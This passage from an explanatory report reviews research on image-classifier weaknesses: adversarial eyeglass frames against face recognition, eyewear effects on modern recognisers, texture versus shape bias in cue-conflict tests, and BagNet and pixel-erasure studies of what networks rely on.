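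If the conjecture is right, the frames had two opposite effects. Their colours, computed from the network's weights, lowered Sharif's score, while their presence raised it, as any ordinary pair of glasses would have. The second effect arose without any search, from the choice of training photographs, in which glasses separated one person from the other nine as well as any feature of his face did. Relying on glasses would be the same kind of shortcut as recognising a bus by its paint.

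The association may also have helped Bhagavatula. She impersonated Sharif on the ten-person network, and of the three impersonations tried there, hers held up best when the threshold applied. Wearing any glasses might have made the network somewhat more likely to identify her as him. The researchers didn't draw this connection, and confirming it would require a test with plain frames.

In 2019, Sharif and colleagues tested plain frames more generally by adding glasses to photographs, with ordinary patterns that had not been computed to fool a network. A network trained to recognise ten people failed to recognise the wearer 7.81% of the time, and one trained on 143 people failed 26.87% of the time. The researchers suspected that some people's training photographs had never included glasses, so they retrained both networks with glasses added to copies of everyone's photographs. The failure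 rates fell below 5%. The glasses covered as much of the face as before, so most of the earlier errors must have come from what the networks had learned about glasses rather than from the features the frames hid.

The remedy worked less well on OpenFace. The researchers had to add a layer and many more pictures of people wearing glasses, and the system still failed to recognise people in plain frames 14% of the time on the ten-person version and 22% on the larger one.

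The 2019 results also raise a doubt about the original conjecture. All four networks had trained on pictures of everyone in glasses, so glasses should no longer have helped them identify Sharif in particular. Yet frames made by the 2016 method never hid him from three of the networks, and hid him from the fourth in only 36% of images. The same method hid Bauer and Bhagavatula in 82% to 100% of images. Something else about Sharif's face or photographs may have made him hard to hide, in 2016 as well. Retraining the original ten-person network on photographs of him without glasses would have distinguished between these explanations.

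### Whether the network sees a celebrity in the frames

The program looked for colours for Bauer's glasses that would raise Milla Jovovich's score when combined with photographs of him. It didn't look for a pattern that resembled Jovovich by itself, and the researchers didn't report how the network classified the frames alone or on another person. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that the frames carried a portrait of her that only a computer could make out. The network also had to choose among ten names. Its average confidence in Jovovich was 78%, so her score was usually well ahead of those of the nine other people on the list, but she wasn't compared with anyone else.

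Frames made for dodging weren't designed to make the network see any particular person, but they still produced wrong names. Some didn't have to be designed for a particular wearer. In digital tests in 2019, a set of ten patterns computed from photographs of 100 people let more than 90% of the remaining people avoid recognition by a 143-person network, if each person used whichever pattern worked for them.

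A weaker version of the popular reading could still be true. A new network learned something about real cats from the perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues added to photographs of birds. Bauer's frames might also contain patterns that are common in photographs of Jovovich. If so, they should raise her score on a separately trained network too. The 2019 tests of transfer between networks covered only dodging. Of the digital patterns that hid people from the 2016 type of network, 63% to 88% also worked on OpenFace, but only 10% to 12% of the patterns that worked on OpenFace also worked on the 2016 type. At least some of the patterns therefore exploited peculiarities of one design.

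People shown the frames noticed something odd about the colours. In an online study, 301 participants judged 61% of ordinary designs to be real, compared with 47% of the 2019 patterns and 34% of the wearable patterns made by the 2016 method. Nobody asked them whether they could find a face in the eyewear.

### Eyewear and current face recognition

Most current recognisers turn each photograph into a list of numbers and treat two photographs as the same person if the lists are similar enough. They can therefore compare people who were not in the training data. They have no final stage that chooses from a fixed list of names, where glasses could become associated with one name, but eyewear affects them in other ways.

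Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues tested two recognisers of this kind in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021). With the threshold set so that one in 1,000 pairs of strangers would match, the better one, ArcFace, failed to match 9.13% of same-person pairs with eyeglasses and 6.45% without. Beards had the opposite effect, although they also cover part of the face. The researchers suggested that networks can learn to use a beard as a mark of identity because people keep beards for years but change their glasses more often.

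Dark glasses impair recognition more. For *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) digitally added sunglasses to 15,088 sharp portraits and searched for each person in a collection of ordinary portraits. The sunglasses lowered the scores of correct matches about as much as strong blur or shrinking the face to 37 by 37 pixels, even though the pictures still looked sharp. The wrong person came first in at most 0.5% of searches with sunglasses alone, but in up to 4.5% when the picture was also blurred. Larger collections would produce more errors.

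Part of this loss comes from the mismatch between a face with sunglasses and a portrait without them. When Tian and colleagues added sunglasses to the stored portraits too, they recovered 28% to 38% of the lost accuracy, even though this revealed no more of the eyes. Training data also matter. Only about 3.8% of the four million pictures in a widely used training set showed dark sunglasses. In a smaller set, raising the share from zero to 23% reduced false identifications of women by 43% and eliminated those of men.

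Official testing treats eyewear mainly as a fault in the photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates software that checks portraits for defects. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) lists separate tests for eyeglasses, sunglasses and other coverings. In a presentation of the programme, Yang (2025) gave "Remove eyeglasses" as an example of the advice such software might show someone taking a passport picture. A check like this could stop patterned frames at a passport booth, but not on people walking past a surveillance camera. NIST's eyewear tests also measure whether software detects glasses, not whether a recogniser can resist a pattern designed to mislead it.

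Recognisers can improve when developers prepare them for a particular covering. Lab Manager reported that, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, NIST found some developers had made clear progress with masked faces. *PLGSA-Transformer* (a 2026 paper on masked faces) describes a recogniser that focuses on the area around the eyes, and its examples include a correct match for a masked child in eyeglasses and a cap. The examples were chosen to show successes, so they don't establish how often glasses cause errors. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (2026) says that even methods designed for covered faces remain sensitive to lighting and to which accessory is worn.

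Patterns designed to mislead still have some effect. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), researchers applied patterns directly to the faces of 20 volunteers. The patterns moved typical similarity scores much closer to the threshold for rejecting a match, but not always past it. Several volunteers also reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the patterns.

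## A cat with elephant skin: texture against shape

The colours on the eyeglass frames came from a search aimed at one network. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether an ordinary surface pattern could outweigh an object's shape without such a search. One picture showed a cat with elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 gave 63.9% confidence to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", which left about 0.1% for everything else, including every kind of cat.

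Researchers disagreed at the time about what such networks learn. The common view was that the networks combine edges into parts such as wheels, then recognise whole objects by their shape. But experiments had shown that networks could still classify pictures when the overall shape was not intact, and that they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but not its texture.

### Making a picture with two possible answers

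Geirhos and colleagues made their test pictures as follows:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and keyboard. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category.
2. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that every network could recognise both ingredients on their own.
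3. A style-transfer program combined an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of a picture until a network's responses match the object photograph in their layout and the texture picture in their overall statistics, such as which detectors tend to respond together.
4. They repeated this for 1,280 pairs. In 80 of these the shape and the texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 pictures with a conflict.

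Researchers call the results cue-conflict images. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface like this, so for many man-made objects the researchers used pictures of many copies side by side. They defined a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, and a picture filled with bottles roughly fits that definition, even though each bottle has a shape.

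Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The table shows how the answers divided between shape and texture, leaving out those that matched neither.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
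| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The instructions made little difference to people's answers. A second group, told to ignore the textures, answered almost exactly like the first. A third group, told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still gave many shape answers. How the pictures were made mattered more for the networks. Their preference for texture was weaker when the researchers cut each texture out along an object's outline and left the background white.

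### What the score leaves out

The first column of the table is the shape bias. If $S$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $T$ the number that match the texture,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S + T}$$

The formula for shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 300 shape answers and 700 texture answers. Its shape bias is 0.30. A second network also gives 300 shape answers, but only 300 texture answers, and labels the other 400 images as something else. Its shape bias is 0.50, although it is no better at recognising shapes and much worse at recognising textures.

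A network's shape bias is the share of its answers matching either shape or texture that match shape, so it can rise simply because the network gives fewer texture answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, then retrained only its last layer to name objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on object labels from the start. It labelled 14.2% of pictures by shape, compared with 13.5% for the other network. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which made up 29.8% of its labels compared with 48.2%.

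The formula also leaves out the pictures a network fails to recognise at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

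### Training on restyled photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favour texture because it is usually enough to classify ImageNet pictures. One piece of evidence came from BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that process only small patches of a picture and can't relate distant parts. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70.0% of photographs.

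The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This made texture useless as a clue to the label while mostly preserving the large outlines. They used a different style-transfer program from the one that made the test pictures, so that a network couldn't do well on the test just by adapting to one program's output.

After training on the restyled pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on them, but the BagNet with the smallest patches scored only 10.0%, so small patches were no longer enough to recognize the objects. Training on restyled photographs also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design hadn't changed, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

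The researchers also tested whether restyling improved networks in other ways. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a score for locating objects in a separate collection, and an error score averaged over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. All the networks trained on restyled pictures started from one already trained on ordinary photographs.

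| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Locating objects | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvements to shape, but the table only partly supports this. The network trained further on restyled pictures alone did slightly worse than the ordinary one on damaged pictures, and the gains appeared only when the researchers mixed restyled and ordinary pictures. Greater variety in the training pictures might explain those gains just as well as greater use of shape would. Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that restyling can make networks more robust whether or not it increases their shape bias.

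### Crops, colour, blur and noise

People don't grow up seeing restyled photographs, so Hermann and colleagues looked for more natural influences. They first checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H made of tiny Fs. Some networks were trained to name the large letter and others the small one. Both designs learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones.

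One cause is a routine step in training. To vary the photographs, training programs usually cut a random rectangle from each one, sometimes as small as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it. A crop from the side of a school bus may show yellow paint and part of a window, but not the outline of the bus. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

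They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The second and third columns of figures are shares of all cue-conflict images, including those a network labelled as neither the shape nor the texture.

| Change to the training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
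| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Here shape answers more than tripled, while the share of pictures given neither the shape label nor the texture label stayed close to 40%, so the rise is not just an effect of the formula. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that texture had been a useful clue to many ImageNet labels. Hermann and colleagues give the example of dog breeds, many of which have similar shapes but different coats.

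Other choices mattered less. Replacing the sliding detectors with a form of attention changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network trained with one method that uses no labels reached 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same distortions reached 40.4%, so the distortions probably explain most of that gain.

Even the texture-biased networks held considerable information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a standard AlexNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in cue-conflict images from the output of the network's last convolutional layer. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, while one trained to identify texture was right 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Chance was 6.25%. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so part of the bias arises late, when the network turns its responses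 into a label.

A higher shape bias doesn't make a network human-like in every respect. According to *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), similar distortions raised the shape bias of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, but the ResNet's mistakes coincided less with people's than before.

### Larger models and models trained on captions

Shape bias also rose as networks and training sets grew. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images. Most earlier models scored between 20% and 30%. The image generators that Jaini and colleagues used as classifiers scored even higher than 87%, though the noise in that method may have hidden the textures.

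One of the larger versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, has a shape bias of about 60%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured vision-language models, many of which use CLIP or a related model to process pictures. When the models had to choose from a list of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they wrote a short description instead, most fell in nearly the same range. The commercial models in the comparison, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old.

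Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that combining pictures with language changes which cues a model uses. But when they compared 11 models with the image networks inside them, two models had a significantly higher shape bias, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven differed little. Most of the models' advantage in shape bias over an ordinary ResNet-50 must therefore already be present in their image networks. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to an image network's training shifts its answers from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images made from small photographs.

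Gavrikov and colleagues varied one trained model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the question, with little effect on how often it recognised either the shape or the texture. Prompts that favoured texture were often more effective than those that favoured shape.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns see a blurred, washed-out world with little colour, and their sight takes years to mature. ImageNet networks see sharp photographs from the first day of training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference helps to explain the texture bias. They collected measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25 and degraded the training photographs to match, with three adjustments that weakened as the simulated age rose:

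- Blur imitated poor sharpness of vision.
- Blending each photograph with a grey copy imitated weak colour vision.
- A filter imitated poor sensitivity to contrast. It split each picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deleted those too faint for someone of that age to detect.

In one version, each pass through the training photographs stood for two months of life. All tests used sharp pictures.

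The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, it had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 62.99%. The mildest version of the infant training raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65.03%. A balanced version raised the shape bias to 83% but lost about four points of accuracy. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%, about what four-year-olds score.

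Earlier work on this idea had concentrated on blur. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues found that blur alone raised the shape bias only from 34% to 41%, while the contrast filter alone raised it to 73% and all three adjustments together raised it to 85%. Their explanation is that strong, coarse wave patterns carry an object's overall structure, whereas faint ones add mostly texture. Blur removes only fine detail, so it leaves the faint coarse patterns in place. The network also ended up with a lower shape bias when the researchers showed it the same degraded pictures in shuffled order instead of starting with the most degraded.

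Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures without swapped textures, in which the elements of a natural scene form an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.71% of pictures, and the most strongly infant-trained one in 36.21%. Two general-purpose models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, named it in 15.17% and 21.24%, even though the prompt asked them to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs named it in 14.32%. Such networks are among the most shape-biased by the cue-conflict score, so a high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a network can find a shape in other kinds of pictures.

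### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

The title of Burgert and colleagues' 2025 paper directly contradicts that of the 2018 paper. They object to how the cue-conflict pictures present texture and to how people gave their answers.

Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture. In a picture of a boat with the texture of a chair, parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that labels it "chair" may be responding to those parts.

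Second, the program spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only one place. A picture of an aeroplane in a clock texture has clock patterns all over the sky. Convolutional networks add up evidence from every position, so the texture has an advantage it would not have in an ordinary photograph.

Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Someone unsure whether to report a cat or an elephant could match the picture against these outlines, which may have encouraged answers based on shape.

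The 2018 control group weakens this third objection. Its members tried to report the texture and also had an icon for it, but they still gave many shape answers. So the icons probably explain only part of the gap between people and networks.

A cue-conflict image shows which of two clues a network follows when they disagree. Burgert and colleagues add that this may not be the clue the network most needs in an ordinary photograph, where the two agree.

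### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained, to measure how much recognition depends on each cue rather than which cue is preferred. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, in the smoothed, scrambled and grey versions described at the start of the report. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph. They answered by clicking on written names instead of icons, and could also choose "not clear".

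The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Coarse scrambling (3 × 3) | Fine scrambling (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
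| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when images lost most of their fine texture, and 83% when coarse scrambling broke up the outline. It kept 28% under fine scrambling, which also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a texture bias in the cue-conflict test.

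The comparison between columns is not entirely fair, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers found that a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while fine scrambling left only about 18% of the shape. A network that used texture and shape equally would therefore lose more from the scrambling. Scrambling also creates new edges where the squares meet, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

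Comparisons within a column avoid the first problem, because every observer saw the same alteration. After smoothing, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network therefore depended on fine texture far more than people did, even if it also depended on local shape. The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with very high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

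Better training closed much of the gap. The same ResNet-50 design, trained with a newer recipe, kept 62% after fine scrambling, and CLIP almost matched people in every column. But EfficientNet, also a fairly recent network, did even worse than the standard ResNet-50 on fine scrambling.

### Blank backgrounds and cleaner pictures

Doshi and colleagues tested the objection about backgrounds by measuring 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from everything except the object. The models' scores shifted consistently and substantially towards shape. For ordinary networks, a blank background raised the shape score about as much as training on restyled photographs did. A blank background also makes an outline easier to pick out, so the shift may have two causes, but either way the score depends heavily on something outside the object.

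Training on restyled photographs also did little for the networks' results on Doshi and colleagues' test with rearranged pieces.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict images. They selected ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They used 300 photographs of each category to make 6,000 pictures that isolate the relevant cue, and inspected the pictures by hand.

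They also showed samples of the old and new pictures to 88 people and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on shape rose from 0.73 with the old pictures to 0.98 with the new ones, and agreement on texture rose from 0.29 to 0.80. People often couldn't agree on what the old textures were, so a label that matches neither cue may be wrong because the picture was unclear.

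The new score uses a network's full list of 1,000 labels. If the correct label comes first, the picture earns 1 point, if second 1/2, and if hundredth 1/100. The average over $N$ pictures is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label for picture $i$. Reporting shape and texture sensitivity separately avoids the weakness of the old formula, because a network can no longer gain on shape merely by getting worse at texture. Dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a texture preference.

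For a standard ResNet-50 this preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. The new figure is nearly even, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing, because none of the new pictures forces a network to choose between a cat and an elephant. The shape pictures and texture pictures come from different categories, so the balance depends partly on which categories the researchers chose.

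The new pictures also help with a dispute about whether shape bias makes networks more accurate. With the old pictures, the more accurate networks leaned towards texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but towards shape among different designs trained in the same way. With the new pictures, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate networks leaned towards shape in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to shape and to texture, so the most accurate networks used both.

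### Whether "texture bias" is the right name

The 2018 result still describes how certain networks classify certain pictures. Hermann and colleagues repeated it with networks they had trained themselves, and researchers still use the cue-conflict test. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network partly to imitate another that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges well. The imitating network's shape bias moved close to the human range. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they treated this score only as evidence of a change in preference. They concluded from the score and other tests that the network depended less on fine texture and more on edges. For instance, when they cut up photographs and shuffled the pieces, their network lost accuracy faster than an ordinary one, which is independent evidence that it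 relied more on shape.

The result applies best to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the usual crops and few other distortions, and doesn't hold for image-recognition systems in general. The same design can score from about 20% to 90% depending on its training, so the bias isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks.

"Texture" is also too narrow a name for the cue. Some of the original textures were crowds of small bottles, style transfer copies bits of contour, and the standard ResNet-50 did worst when fine scrambling broke up the parts of objects. All these cases involve small patterns, whether the grain of a surface or the curve of a handle, so "local bias" would be a better term. It would also cover the BagNets, which recognise most ImageNet photographs from small patches alone, and the stripes labelled a school bus, since any small part of that picture contains the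 same yellow and black edges as the rest.

The original name is accurate for some tasks. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on satellite and aerial pictures, and smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. Categories such as fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a network that ignored their texture would have little else to identify them by. On most of the medical collections they tested, removing colour reduced accuracy most noticeably, probably because colour helps identify stained tissue and skin disease.

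## Pictures cut up, rearranged or mostly erased

A classifier could recognise a school bus from its wheels, windows and paint without using the fact that the windows are above the wheels. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well this strategy works on ImageNet. They built BagNet, the small-patch network that also appeared in the texture experiments, so that it could use only this strategy.

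### A network that ignores where things are

BagNet takes its name from "bag of words" programs, which sort documents by counting words and ignoring their order. Before deep learning, similar programs classified pictures by counting small visual patterns. The best of them ranked the correct ImageNet label among their top five for about 75% of pictures.

BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three detectors replaced by detectors that cover a single position. In an ordinary ResNet-50, later layers draw on ever larger areas of the picture. In BagNet this growth stops at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network classifies a picture in three steps:

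1. It converts every patch of that width into 2,048 numbers. The patches overlap.
2. From these numbers alone, it calculates 1,000 scores for the patch, one per category.
3. It averages each category's scores over all the patches and applies softmax to the averages.

If $s_i(p_n)$ is the score of patch $n$ for category $i$, the score for the whole picture is

$$z_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_i(p_n)$$

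The score is an average over patches, so it doesn't depend on their order. Moving a bus's wheel to its roof would change the score only by altering the patches that straddle the edges of the cut.

The table shows how accurate BagNet is on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues later measured how often its first label was correct.

| Patch width | Share of the picture in one patch | First label correct | Correct label in the top five |
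|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | whole picture | 76.1% | 92.9% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet is about as accurate as a standard AlexNet. It is also easy to inspect, because each patch contributes separately to the score. Much of the evidence came from parts of the object, such as eyes, legs and beaks. For the tench, a large fish, some of the strongest evidence came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people photographed with a tench usually hold it up. For grooms, strong evidence came from the place where a suit meets a neck.

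BagNet labels about three in five ImageNet photographs correctly without relating any two things more than 33 pixels apart, so ImageNet is a weak test of whether a network has learned how the parts of an object fit together. But other networks may not work the same way. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets another 15% of the photographs right, and it might use the arrangement of parts for those alone or for the easier ones too.

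### Whether ordinary networks also add up parts

For BagNet, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does. The evolved fooling images gave a hint of something similar in AlexNet, since extra copies of a part often raised its confidence. Brendel and Bethge tested other networks by covering patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If $\delta_i$ is the change that covers patch $i$, BagNet's scores satisfy

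$$z(x) - z\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\, z(x) - z(x + \delta_i) \,\big]$$

as long as the covered patches are far enough apart. The loss from covering all of them equals the sum of the separate losses. A network that relates distant parts should break this rule. Covering one wheel of a bicycle might cost it little while the other is visible, for example, whereas covering both might cost it a lot.

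VGG-16, an older convolutional network, roughly followed the rule for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from it. VGG-16 also kept 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1%, after a program scattered the small patterns in the pictures while preserving their statistics, although people found many of the scattered pictures hard to recognise. The program doesn't work for ResNets, so this test covered only VGG-16.

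In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares. They searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of a network's original confidence when the rest were blurred. ResNet-50 needed about seven squares on average and the transformer Swin-T about eight.

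The networks differed more in how they responded when such a set lost further squares. The researchers counted the smaller sets that still preserved half the original confidence, and found an average of 297 for ResNet-50, 5,360 for the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T and 7,268 for Swin-T. ResNet-50 tended to be confident if any one of several small groups of squares was visible, and to lose confidence quickly when a group was incomplete. In the two newer networks, confidence built up from many squares together, so it fell more gradually as squares were removed.

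Self-attention can't be the whole reason, because ConvNeXt doesn't use it. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal numbers. Networks that rescale them using statistics from a batch of training pictures behaved more like ResNet-50. However, the squares always stayed in their original places, so the experiment measured how many parts a network needs, not whether their positions matter.

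### Confidence from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, erased far more. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident in its original label, using the following procedure:

1. The program blanks out each remaining pixel in turn and records how far the confidence falls.
2. It permanently removes the pixel whose loss mattered least.
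3. It repeats the first two steps until no pixels are left.
4. It restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

CIFAR-10 pictures have only 1,024 pixels, and a ResNet-18 needed an average of 2.5% of them, about 26, to be 99% confident. The fragments look like scattered coloured dots. Four people tried to name the object in 100 pictures that retained 5% of their pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people shown whole pictures. With half the pixels visible, they reached 68.2%. The comparison favours the networks, because the program chose the pixels that mattered to the networks rather than those most useful to people.

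ImageNet photographs are too large for this procedure, which would have to run the network about four billion times per picture. Carter and colleagues instead used gradients to choose which 100 pixels to remove at each step. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident. For a pizza, the remaining pixels lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

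Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of a picture that contain nothing meaningful to people. Many of the remaining pixels in ImageNet photographs were near the edges, so they inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the location of the pixels depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also favoured the edges, whereas the slower procedure had mostly found pixels elsewhere.

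A more basic objection is that the pixels that are enough to produce a label need not be the ones the network used to label the whole picture. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a similar search on a vision transformer, but for randomly chosen labels. In every example, the search found a sparse set of pixels from the photograph that gave the random label more than 90% confidence. If the right selection of pixels can make the network give a photograph almost any label, the method resembles an adversarial attack that deletes pixels instead of altering them. The sky pixels may then be weak evidence of how the network normally recognises a traffic light.

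### Whether the fault lies in the dataset

Carter and colleagues argued against treating the fragments as accidents of one network. They reduced every training and test picture to its chosen pixels, then trained new networks on the training fragments alone and tested them on the test fragments. They repeated this with pixels chosen at random. The table shows accuracy when training and testing used the same kind of picture.

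| Network and pictures | Whole pictures | Chosen pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% of pixels | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% of pixels | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 10% of pixels | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The new networks classified unseen fragments almost as accurately as other networks classify whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues concluded that the fragments contain real statistical regularities of the datasets. If so, a network that learns them is doing what its training rewards, and the problem won't show up in its test score, because the test pictures contain the same regularities. Improving the pictures might then help more than improving the training methods.

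The results in the "chosen pixels" column are weaker evidence than they seem. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the positions of the retained pixels can reveal the label even if their colours don't. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a program keeps only the pixels on the object, a new network can answer correctly from the position of the blank area alone. Rong and colleagues were studying methods that rank pixels by importance, but Carter and colleagues' experiment has the same structure, because a trained network had selected the pixels in each picture, including the test pictures, to support the label it had already given.

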